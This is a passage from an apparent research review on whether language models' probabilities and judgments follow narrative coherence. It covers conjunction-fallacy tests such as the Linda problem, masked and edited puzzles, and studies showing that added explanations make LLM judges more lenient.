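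Word frequency also affected the results, but relatedness still mattered after Michaelov and colleagues accounted for it. All the impossible sentences put a lifeless thing in a role that only a living one can fill. They also test topical relatedness, which is cruder than narrative coherence. "Medication" belongs to the same topic as "cure", but a medication that discovers a cure makes a worse story than a guest who does. So a related word can get a higher token probability than an unrelated one even when it makes the sentence impossible and the story less sensible.

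The models may still have the information needed to tell these events apart. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of sentences, such as chilling a drink with ice and chilling it with fire, and subtracted the numbers a model computes internally for one sentence from those for the other. Averaging these differences over many pairs gave them a direction along which they could place new sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this direction separated probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. This also held for pairs with misleadingly related words, some of which came from the set of English sentences that Michaelov and colleagues used. Low accuracy in the table above is therefore better evidence about string probability as a measure than about what the models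 have learned.

### When the detail comes before the answer

Added detail often comes before the scored text. If a researcher puts a paragraph about Australia before a question about its capital and then records the probability of "Canberra", the probabilities of the paragraph's tokens aren't multiplied into the score. The paragraph affects the score only because the probability of "Canberra" is conditional on it, and the chain rule doesn't limit how that probability changes. It might rise from 0.80 to 0.95 after a paragraph about the national parliament, or fall to 0.50 after one about Sydney's harbour, even if neither paragraph names the capital.

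P(True) is also a conditional probability. It scores only the token "True", so a longer claim is not automatically penalized for its length. A model could give "True" a probability of 0.3 for "Linda is a bank teller" and 0.5 for "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". The two numbers come from separate prompts, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that they satisfy the conjunction rule.

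*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such conditional probabilities follow narrative coherence, using 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychological study of reading. The two stories in a pair have the same introduction, ending and target sentence, such as one in which Mary orders a cheeseburger. They differ only in a passage before the target sentence, which fits what follows in one version and conflicts with it in the other, for example because Mary is a strict vegetarian. Because the target sentence is identical in both, its length and wording can't explain a difference in its perplexity.

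All six models tested, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, had a higher average perplexity on the target sentence in the incoherent version of a story. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 6.3 to 11.7 on original stories in which a character acts against an established trait, and from 16.0 to 31.3 on those in which an event doesn't suit its setting. The models' explicit judgments showed a much smaller difference between the versions. Asked to rate coherence from 1 to 7, Llama 3.1 70B gave the coherent stories 6.5 on average and the incoherent ones 4.6, but Qwen2.5 7B gave both 6.6. Across the models, perplexity identified the incoherent story 69% to 88% of the time, and true-or-false judgments of coherence were right 52% to 77% of the time.

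The comparison is a little unfair to the explicit judgments, because de Langis and colleagues had to know which sentence contained the conflict (the target sentence) to compute the perplexity, while the models had to find it themselves and give their verdict at the end of the story. By then, the internal signs of incoherence had also weakened. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers was 80% to 96% accurate at the end of the target sentence, but only 60% to 82% at the end of the story. De Langis and colleagues also point out that perplexity may track how unexpected an event is, and good stories contain many unexpected events that make sense.

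The higher perplexity is justified because a vegetarian is less likely to order a cheeseburger, so her diet is evidence about what she will order. There would be a bias only if the text became easier to predict after adding detail that isn't evidence for it.

### Stories that only seem to fit

*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. The study gave ten language models short Dutch stories from psychology experiments on coherence illusions, in which a faulty story reads smoothly because something in it matches a later word. In one story, Megan finds a bowl of fruit in a hotel lobby, eats one piece and leaves another. The next morning she "again" eats an apple, which makes sense only if the first piece was an apple. The study measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability, so each additional bit means that the text is half as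 probable. The table gives the average surprisal of the phrase after "again" in GEITje, a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, over 36 sets of such stories.

| Earlier in the story | Does "again" make sense? | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| She ate a yellow apple but not a green apple | Yes | 5.1 |
| She ate a yellow apple but not a green pear | Yes | 6.2 |
| She ate a yellow pear but not a green apple | No | 10.7 |
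| She ate a yellow pear but not a green pear | No | 19.4 |

Megan doesn't eat an apple in either of the last two rows, but mentioning one still lowers the surprisal by almost 9 bits, which makes the phrase more than 400 times as probable. The two middle rows mention the same fruits and differ in which one she ate. The phrase is about 20 times as probable in the coherent version, so the model's predictions do reflect what happened, but mentioning the word has a larger effect. In a much smaller model, with 125 million parameters, mentioning the word made the phrase about 60 times as probable, and coherence made it about twice as probable. All ten models had lower surprisal when the faulty story mentioned the matching word. People also read the faulty phrase faster after a matching word.

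Some of this is reasonable as a prediction of text, because a writer who has mentioned apples is more likely to mention them again, and a hotel that offers apples one day may well offer them the next. But it would be wrong to read the same probability as confidence that Megan ate an apple on both days. The effect may also have little to do with the story as a whole. Takmaz and colleagues connect it to earlier work on contextual entrainment, in which language models give more probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even if it is irrelevant.

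### What training on prediction favours

The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting text, and false text can be as predictable as true text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced all the errors in problems of the same type. For example, the rule might always expand a(b + c) as ab + c. These errors were consistent with one another across the whole training text, which is a different kind of coherence from that of a story.

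Measuring a preference for the correct answer is harder than it looks. Suppose that a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text, and that an error can take ten equally likely forms. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so the correct answer wins every one-to-one comparison by a wide margin, even though right and wrong answers have the same total. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong answers that the procedure could have produced:

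share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + ΣP(wrong)].

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the consistent false rule, or 49.3% on problems where all the solutions were equally long. Comparing the correct solution only with the one error in the training text would have given 77.6% for random errors. Krestnikov withdrew some claims from the first version of the paper because they depended on such comparisons. One was that models favour the truth more strongly when a false system takes more information to describe.

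The contrast also appeared in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, which scored 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against the consistent rule. When the errors varied in a way the model could learn to predict from a digit in the problem, the score fell to between 43% and 45%. This doesn't establish that the models favoured the false system, because a model that was merely less sure of the correct answer would also score below 50%, and the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong one that matched the pattern in the training text.

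How often a falsehood appears in training also affects the probability a model gives it. The smallest model gave the false solution more probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. In a roughly comparable test with real text, Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher per-token probability in 46% to 49% of pairs.

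In these experiments, training on prediction discouraged errors that were hard to predict but gave truth no advantage over a consistent falsehood that appeared equally often. Truth did have an advantage over one consistent false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution. The correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. If large models learn in the same way, their token probabilities could be as high for a well-organized false system as for a true one. It is far from certain that they do, because the models tested are tiny by current standards, most of the evidence comes from artificial mathematics, and none of the models went through the later training that chatbots receive.

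Ordinary text also gives a model more evidence against a false claim about the world, since such a claim usually conflicts with many true ones. Krestnikov tested a version of this by adding steps that checked the false rule's results against other kinds of problems. The correct solution then won 71% of one-to-one comparisons in the smallest model, up from 47%, and 60% in the model with 86 million parameters. He didn't compute the summed share for this condition, so some of that gain may come from one-to-one comparisons inflating the result.

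## Conjunction-fallacy tests on language models

The chain rule limits the probabilities a model gives to strings, but no similar rule constrains the answers it writes, so a chatbot can say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Since 2023, researchers have tested how often chatbots make this error. The tests are easy to mark because they put the added detail in the claim itself, so the conjunction rule determines the right answer.

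### The first tests

In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), Suri, Slater and colleagues first gave the Linda problem itself to ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and consistently got it wrong. Gaurav Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT gave the right answer. Suri and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had used human feedback to correct the model.

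They therefore wrote a new problem. A woman with long hair and a colorful coat sits reading in the corner of a cafe. Is she more likely to be an artist, or an artist who likes to read? ChatGPT chose the longer description in 18 of 20 conversations, as did 10 of 20 people. When asked for their reasons, all ten people who chose "an artist" recognized that a combination is less likely than one of its parts. ChatGPT chose "an artist" only once, and its reason was instead that someone who is reading doesn't necessarily like to read.

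The error may be tiny in this case, because the description strongly suggests that the woman likes to read. If the probability that she is an artist is 0.20, and 95% of artists who sit reading in cafes like to read, then the probability that she is an artist who likes to read is 0.19. ChatGPT's choice was wrong, but it could have come from misjudging the difference between the two probabilities by little more than a percentage point.

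*Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?* (2024) used a larger set of problems, covering six kinds of error that people make when they judge probability by resemblance. All four models tested made such errors, and their written reasoning often relied on a stereotype instead of the facts in the problem.

The Linda problem has become a poor test of language models because textbooks, articles and web pages print it together with its solution, and developers train models on such text. A model that answers correctly may have applied the conjunction rule, or it may have learned that "bank teller" is the right answer to the question about Linda. Researchers call this contamination, and to avoid it they need problems that have the same logic but that the model hasn't seen.

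### New stories and new names

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, generated hundreds of conjunction problems, many of them from short stories. In one, Michelle is extremely hungry and finds nothing in her refrigerator. The model has to decide whether she is more likely to buy food at the grocery store, or to buy food there for a particular reason, which GPT-4 supplied. Other problems added a purpose to an event, or a second symptom to a patient's first. Jiang and colleagues made two versions of each of 400 problems, one with an added detail that suited the story and one with an unrelated detail.

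The table shows how often a model got only one of the two versions right when it answered without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Right only when the detail was irrelevant | Right only when the detail fitted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 360 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 357 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 321 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 241 | 17 |
| Mistral Large | 388 | 8 |

GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in at least 360 of the 400 problems with a fitting detail. With three worked examples in the prompt, there was only one problem where its answer was right with a fitting detail and wrong with an irrelevant one, or the reverse. The examples helped Claude 3 Opus much less. It still got 140 problems right only when the detail was irrelevant, and 9 only when the detail fitted.

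These results come closer than most to a test of narrative coherence, since only the fitting details complete a story. But an irrelevant detail also makes the longer statement much less probable. Few readers would choose the option that Michelle buys food because her neighbor has painted a fence. The models may have done better on such problems because the two statements differed more in probability.

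Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models rely on having seen the Linda problem before. They gave the models one solved example before each of 500 new problems, either the Linda problem or a problem about a man called Bob. Llama 3 70B solved 253 problems with the Linda example but not the Bob example, and 18 with the Bob example but not the Linda example. For GPT-4 Turbo the numbers were 110 and 13. GPT-4o showed no such advantage from the Linda example when it answered directly (14 and 18), but did when it reasoned step by step (64 and 22).

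The Bob example differed from the Linda example in more than the name, so the comparison isn't clear evidence that the name matters. The Bob example told a different story and listed its two options in the opposite order. In most of the test problems, as Jiang and colleagues describe them, the shorter statement came first, so a model that copied the letter of the example's answer would have done well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example.

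A third test replaced celebrities with unknown people. One problem asked whether Taylor Swift's first show on a future tour is more likely to be a flop, or to be a flop on a tour that eventually sells over a million tickets. Another version replaced Swift with "Lauren". Of 100 such problems, GPT-4o got 19 right only with the unknown name and 3 right only with the celebrity's. But for the OpenAI and Meta models, the difference was statistically significant in only 10 of 36 combinations of model and prompt. A celebrity's name is also real evidence about ticket sales, so it should raise the probability of the longer statement, though never above that of the shorter one.

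### Masked words

Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, went further and replaced the descriptive words in the cafe problem with meaningless codes. The options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who 4l5i". No reader can have a stereotype about a b321, but the longer statement still adds a condition to the shorter one.

With the original words, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B chose the longer description in all 60 runs. Google's Gemini declined to answer in 19 of 20 runs and chose the longer description in the other. Chadimová and colleagues then tried two masked versions, one that kept neutral labels, such as "a property describing their hair", and one that had only the codes.

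| Model | Correct with original words | Correct with codes and labels | Correct with codes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Masking helped overall, but the models still chose the longer statement in about two-thirds of the masked runs. GPT-4 and Gemini also responded to the labels in opposite ways, which is hard to explain with any general account of how models judge probability. When the models justified their wrong answers, they called the longer statement "more specific", "cohesive" or "providing more content". These reasons are unrelated to women in colorful coats, though models don't necessarily report the real causes of their answers.

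A second experiment put the description in a table and used newer versions of some models. Together, five models gave 11 correct answers in 50 runs with the original words and 32 with codes. Chadimová and colleagues then added two lines to the coded version, one stating that the occupation was possibly linked to the person's hair and the other that the hobby was possibly linked to the person's activity. Correct answers fell from 32 to 14. Llama 3.1 70B went from 8 correct answers out of 10 to none, and Mixtral Large 2 from 7 to none.

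The fall from 32 to 14 is one of the more interesting results on coherence because the added lines mostly supply a connection between the parts of the longer statement. The models still had no familiar stereotype to apply, yet they chose that statement much more often when its parts seemed to belong together. However, the lines also reveal which code stands for an occupation and which for a hobby, and all the runs used a single problem, so the result is promising but tentative.

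Models that reason before answering did better on the cafe problem in its original wording. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking got it right in all ten runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini in six. In the table format, Gemini again scored ten out of ten, but o3-mini scored only three.

### A puzzle without the trick

Another way to detect a memorized answer is to change a famous problem so that the memorized answer becomes wrong. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles to create "unpuzzles" with obvious answers. Their version of the Linda problem states in the description that Linda is a feminist, and the intended answer is the option that mentions this. Because her feminism is given, mentioning it doesn't make that option less probable. A model that has learned to always reject the feminist option in the Linda problem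 will get this version wrong, and OpenAI's o1 did get it wrong.

The pattern held across the set of 97 puzzles, which includes the Linda problem. GPT-4o solved 75% of the original puzzles and 20% of the easier versions. For o1 the figures were 87% and 60%, and for o3, the best model on the easier versions, 88% and 74%. Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the easier versions with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. Every model did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and o1's from 50% to 59%. So some of the errors came from the wording's resemblance to a famous puzzle, not from an inability to handle the logic.

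These results make it risky to treat a correct answer to the Linda problem as a sign of good probabilistic reasoning. They don't show that a coherent story raises a model's confidence. Rejecting the longer statement out of habit is a different fault from accepting it because it makes sense, and one model could have both.

### Results from 2026

*OptimismBench* mainly tests whether a model's estimates for success and failure in the same situation add up to 100%, but it also includes a conjunction test and a test of how models respond to evidence. In both, the model gives probabilities from 0 to 100, with one question per prompt. The conjunction test's shorter and longer statements therefore never appear together, and the prompt gives no cue that the question is a trick.

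The second test checks whether a model's estimates stay in the right order as the evidence gets stronger. Cho and Koshiyama, who built the benchmark, call this dose-response monotonicity. Each scenario comes in four versions, with more evidence for the same conclusion at each step. In an invented example, a student has answered three, five, seven or nine of ten practice questions correctly, depending on the version. If the model puts her chance of passing the exam at 40%, 55%, 50% and 70%, the drop from 55% to 50% is a reversal.

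| Model | Broke the conjunction rule | Reversed the order of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

These are the English results. Across ten languages, Haiku's conjunction rate ranged from 5% to 15%, while Gemini's and Sonnet's stayed at or below 5%. The three models' reversal rates ranged from 26% to 47%.

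A model that ignored the evidence and answered at random would reverse about half of the steps, so a rate near 30% is poor. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that later training fixes the conjunction rule more easily because it is a single comparison, whereas the other test needs consistent answers over four steps. Random variation could also produce the difference between the two tests. If a model's estimates vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its average estimate rises by only 3 points between two steps, single answers will be in the wrong order about a third of the time. Adding a second condition to a claim usually lowers its probability by more than 3 points, so the same variation would rarely make the model violate the conjunction rule.

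Flawed test items could also explain the reversals. Sonnet and Gemini have identical English reversal rates despite coming from different companies. The paper prints none of its evidence sequences, so readers can't check whether each step adds evidence. Still, a low error rate on the conjunction test doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence follows the evidence.

Jev looks much worse. It writes no text, and it chose the longer statement in all 500 responses to one task. Its developer, TypeSafe, designed it for software that needs quick decisions and sells it as a "System One" model, after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking. TypeSafe trained it to give probabilities calibrated against real outcomes.

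That task was an edited version of the Linda problem. Imperatrice and colleagues describe the edited version but do not print its wording. By their description, the edit changed the surface of the problem, but the conjunction rule still applied. In the unpuzzle, the edit made the usual answer wrong.

The order of the options had little effect on these two items. On the original problem, Jev gave the correct option an average probability of 94% when it came first and 87% when it came second. On the edited version, the figures were 2.9% and 2.2%. Jev also returns a number called confidence, which averaged about 95% for its wrong answers on the edited version. With two options, Jev calculates confidence as twice the higher probability minus 1, so it adds no information about whether the answer is right.

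Because one edited item could be a fluke, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios and ran each 500 times. Jev's overall error rate was 54%, but its results varied sharply by scenario. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. On two others, it was always right with one order of the options and always wrong with the other. Although the 15,000 responses measure Jev's behavior on these 30 scenarios very precisely, a different selection of scenarios could easily have produced an error rate of 30% or 70%.

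### Why a model might prefer the longer claim

Tversky and Kahneman blamed the human error on resemblance. Models made more errors when the added detail suited the description and fewer when masking hid the stereotype, as we would expect if they had learned the same stereotypes from human text. But they still made many errors when codes replaced the words, so familiar stereotypes can't be the only cause. A broader preference for statements whose parts fit together would explain more of the results, including the effect of the two lines that linked the codes.

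A model that has memorized a famous problem should solve the original and fail on versions that look different or have a different answer. Jev's results on the two Linda problems fit this pattern well, as do the unpuzzle results. But memorization mainly explains why models get the original right, and it doesn't explain why Jev preferred the longer statement on the edited problem instead of choosing at random.

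A third explanation is that the answers are not errors. In 1999 the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "credible", and that people pick one that makes the description of Linda relevant to the question. "And" is also ambiguous, since a discount for students and pensioners is for anyone who is either. On that reading, "bank teller and feminist" covers more people than "bank teller", so the longer option is the right choice.

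Models learn these words from human writing, so they could easily pick up the same meanings. If that is the whole explanation, they should make few errors when asked for a number, as in *OptimismBench*, and more when asked which statement is "more likely". The results so far fit this prediction, but the studies used different models and problems, and GPT-5 still broke the rule in almost a fifth of its numerical judgments about elections. The meaning of "and" also can't explain the cafe problem, because "an artist who likes to read" doesn't contain the word. Even if the explanation is right, someone who asks a chatbot for a probability could still get a rating of plausibility instead.

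Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo proposed in 2013 that people respond to inductive confirmation, which is how much the evidence raises the probability of the added detail. In one example, they ask whether a person with a degree in violin performance is more likely to be an expert mountaineer or an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons. The degree strongly confirms that the person gives music lessons. Another version replaces the lessons with owning an umbrella, which is very probable but has nothing to do with the violin.

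The degree might raise the probability of giving music lessons from 0.01 to 0.40, while the probability of owning an umbrella stays at 0.90 (these numbers are invented). Tentori, Crupi and Russo found that people made more errors with the music lessons, which the degree supports, even though the umbrella is more probable. A model that works this way would confuse how much the evidence supports a detail with how probable the whole claim is. The tests on models described above can't show whether this happens, because their fitting details are usually both supported and probable, and their irrelevant ones are often neither. A test with a detail like the umbrella, which is probable but not supported by the evidence, would separate the effects of support and probability.

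The last explanation is random noise. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and misread each case with some probability d. A case of A then counts as A with probability 1 − d, and any other case counts as A by mistake with probability d. The average estimate is

(1 − d) × P(A) + d × (1 − P(A)) = (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d.

Suppose d = 0.2 and P(A) = 0.10. The average estimate for A is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.26. If B fits A so well that P(A and B) = 0.09, the average estimate for "A and B" is 0.254. These averages obey the conjunction rule, but individual estimates vary around them. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, "A and B" will get a higher estimate than A 48% of the time.

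| Case | True P(A and B) | Average estimate of A | Average estimate of A and B | Share of judgments that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fits A well | 0.09 | 0.260 | 0.254 | 48% |
| B fits A badly | 0.01 | 0.260 | 0.206 | 35% |
| B fits A well, and d is 0.25 for the conjunction | 0.09 | 0.260 | 0.295 | 60% |

So noise alone can make errors more common when a detail fits, without any preference for good stories. But with equal noise for both statements, the error rate can't exceed 50%, and GPT-4o was wrong on at least 90% of the problems with a fitting detail that Jiang and colleagues gave it. Costello and Watts allow somewhat more noise for conjunctions because they are more complicated, and the last row shows that this can push the rate above 50%. The extra noise pulls estimates toward 0.5, so it raises the estimate for a conjunction only if the conjunction's probability is low.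 This version of the theory predicts that errors will become rare when both statements are probable, which would be easy to test on a model.

Noise in a language model would most naturally appear as variation between runs. Jev showed very little of it, giving the same verdict in all 500 runs for 20 of the 30 scenarios. But a model could also make an unpredictable error that depends on the exact wording and repeats whenever the wording is the same. To detect that kind of noise, researchers have to test many paraphrases of each problem rather than rerun the same prompt.

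None of the five explanations accounts for all the results, and different models may err for different reasons. The evidence for an effect of fit is reasonably good for models from 2023 and 2024 but much weaker for recent chatbots, which rarely break the conjunction rule when they give numerical estimates.

### What a choice leaves out

Even a complete explanation of these errors wouldn't show how much they affect confidence, because a forced choice records only which statement a model picks. Suppose one model gives "artist" a probability of 0.20 and "artist who likes to read" 0.21, while another gives them 0.20 and 0.80. Both choose the longer statement every time, so they look equally biased, even though the gap is 0.01 for the first model and 0.60 for the second.

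Jev's probabilities don't solve this problem, because they only compare the two options with each other. Its 97% for the longer statement is compatible with estimates of 0.20 and 0.21, or with 0.20 and 0.80.

A choice can also stay the same while confidence in it changes a lot. In another test by Imperatrice and colleagues, Jev chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the problem described the outcomes as losses instead of gains, the average probability Jev gave to the gamble rose by 34 percentage points, but its choice changed in only 15 of 500 responses. In an edited version of the problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points and never changed the choice. Such shifts matter to software that acts automatically when confidence is above a threshold, say 80%, and otherwise asks a person.

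*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a version of the Linda problem in which each person rated only one of the two statements. The scale ran from 1 (extremely improbable) to 6 (extremely probable), with 2 meaning "very improbable" and 3 meaning "somewhat probable". "Bank teller" averaged 2.43 and "feminist bank teller" averaged 3.38, so the added detail raised the average rating by almost one point.

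*OptimismBench* collected separate numerical estimates for its conjunction test but reports only how often they broke the rule, not by how much. In the same paper, Cho and Koshiyama measured the effect of adding one favorable or unfavorable sentence to a scenario, for example that a startup's founder had ten years of industry experience or had never founded a startup. The average estimates after the favorable and unfavorable sentences differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet. A founder's experience is evidence about a startup's chances, so some difference is justified, but without likelihood ratios for these sentences, nobody can say whether 20 points is too much.

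## What irrelevant, empty and fabricated text does to confidence

A founder's experience is real evidence about a startup, so it should change an estimate. Researchers have added explanations, unrelated passages and invented news reports to prompts to test whether models also respond to text that only looks like support. The claim stays the same in these experiments, so the conjunction rule doesn't apply. The appropriate change in confidence depends on the likelihood ratio of the added text.

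### Plausible and empty explanations

Developers often use one model, called a judge, to grade another model's answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer. Each judge had to pick one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrote the 180 proposed answers, 96 of which were wrong.

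Each judge saw every answer on its own and with several kinds of text. Three kinds supported the answer: a plain justification, the chain of thought that GPT-5.4 mini wrote with the answer, and arguments that each used one of 41 persuasion techniques. An empty explanation sounded like analysis but mentioned nothing specific in the picture. A mismatched explanation came from a different question in the same field. The table gives the average share of answers the judges rejected.

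| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The judges rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often with the supporting texts, but about 3 points more often with the empty explanation. So a paragraph that only looks like an explanation didn't make them more accepting.

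Even firm verdicts changed. One judge called some wrong answers "definitely incorrect" when they came with no explanation. When the same answers came with a supporting text, it accepted 36% to 39% of them and called 23% "definitely correct". With the empty explanation, it accepted 10% and called 7% "definitely correct". The 10% is a rough estimate of how often a verdict flips just because the prompt is different.

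Right answers benefited too, since the judges rejected only about half as many of them. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and R is the share of right answers rejected, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the judge accepts more readily. With the average rates in the table, a plain justification moves c from −0.46 to −0.84 but d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. Calculating the changes judge by judge, Cai and colleagues found an average fall in c of 0.39 and no clear change in d′.

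This effect is like that of the vivid paragraph that adds ten points to every answer without changing the answers' ranking. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to about 56.5%, so someone looking only at accuracy would miss most of the effect. Even without explanations, the judges were only 1.33 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. With plain justifications, this ratio fell to 1.24.

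With supporting text, the eight open judge models, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters, rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers. Four of the six proprietary models rejected between 4 and 13 points fewer, and the other two rejected more. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with a supporting one. But its rejection rate rose by almost the same amount with the empty explanation, so it was probably reacting to the presence of text rather than its content.

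With explanations added, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rejected between 34.4% and 39.3% of wrong answers, up from 28.1%, and slightly fewer right ones. A judge that checks each explanation against the picture should behave this way. However, the empty explanation, which contained nothing to check, also helped Luna tell right answers from wrong ones. But in a second experiment with photographs of everyday scenes, plain justifications lowered Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

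### Coherence or support

The empty explanation differed from the supporting texts in more than coherence. Cai and colleagues used a separate model to estimate how strongly each text implied the proposed answer. The estimates averaged between 0.49 and 0.70 for the supporting texts and 0.002 for the empty one. Human raters also scored a sample of the texts from 1 to 5 on how well they read as reasoning for the answer. The chains of thought and persuasive arguments scored about 4.5, and the empty explanation scored 2.0. The judges may have responded to the supporting texts' coherence, or simply to their claims about what was in the picture.

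Fluency can't explain the effect, because the empty explanation had the lowest perplexity of all the texts. Persuasive language doesn't explain it either, because the amount of rhetoric in the arguments didn't correlate with how far they lowered rejection across the 41 techniques. Storytelling, one of those techniques, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by about 12 points, slightly less than a plain justification did. If narrative form had much effect of its own, storytelling should have lowered rejection more than the plain justification, although a text of 80 to 100 words about a chart leaves little room for a story.

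A change of layout had a larger effect. The main experiment put the explanation and the answer in separate fields. For six of the open judges, Cai and colleagues also joined them into one response, with the explanation first and the answer in the last sentence. With the four verdicts converted to a scale from 0 to 100, a plain justification raised the average rating of wrong answers by 14 points in the separate layout and 23 points in the joined one. For right answers, the increases were 15 and 18.5 points. Without explanations, ratings were almost the same in both layouts.

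The explanations contained the same evidence in both layouts, so this comparison comes closest in the study to changing a text's coherence while keeping its evidence fixed. But the joined layout also changed the task, because the judge had to decide whether a whole response answered the question correctly, and it may have given some credit for a good explanation.

In the experiment with everyday scenes, each question had one right answer and one wrong answer, which named another object in the same photograph. One version added a red box marking whichever object the proposed answer named, so the box gave no information about whether the answer was right. The judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown alone, 57.5% shown with a plain justification, and 50.3% shown with a justification and a box. The prompt introduced the box as "Candidate Visual Evidence", which may have led the judges to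 give it more weight than it deserved.

Most of these results concern verdicts, which are coarser than stated confidence. In the version closest to stated confidence, the six open judges rated answers from 0 (definitely incorrect) to 10 (definitely correct). Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 6.7 to between 7.9 and 8.2 for wrong answers, and from 8.2 to about 9.2 for right ones.

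These judges could see the picture, so a false description of it should have made them more suspicious of the answer. A description would be useful testimony for a judge that couldn't see the picture. Persuasive arguments also made the judges accept more wrong answers to easy questions. On 70 questions that the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, the arguments lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. But nobody told the judges that GPT-5.4 mini had written a justification for every answer, right or wrong, so they could reasonably take a specific explanation as a sign that someone had looked carefully.

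Warning the judges that an explanation might bias them barely helped. In a test with ten judges and persuasive arguments, the warning raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 24.4% to 25.3%, compared with 40.2% when they saw no explanations. Telling them to be conservative raised the share to 30.4%, but also made them reject more right answers. Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary judges with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, and more reasoning might reduce the effect. But when six open judges reasoned step by step first, supporting texts still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

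### Irrelevant and contradictory passages

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, measured stated confidence directly in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. They asked the models questions from three public datasets, first with no supporting text and then with different kinds of passages. One dataset, SciQ, pairs each science question with a passage that supports the answer.

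When the passage came from a different SciQ question, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.93 to 0.86. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because irrelevant text should leave confidence unchanged. But the passages also lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 53%, the same amount as its confidence fell. The irrelevant passages should not have affected the answers, but since they did, lower confidence was appropriate.

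GPT-3.5 didn't lower its confidence on the right questions, though. Its average confidence was 18 points above its accuracy both with and without the irrelevant passages, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.26 when they were added. Its confidence with the passages must therefore have been too low in some groups of answers and much too high in others.

When Kim and colleagues paired science questions with solutions to mathematics problems, confidence and accuracy stayed closer to their original levels than they did with passages on a nearby subject. A control text therefore has to stay on the topic of the claim, because an obviously unrelated one distracts a model less.

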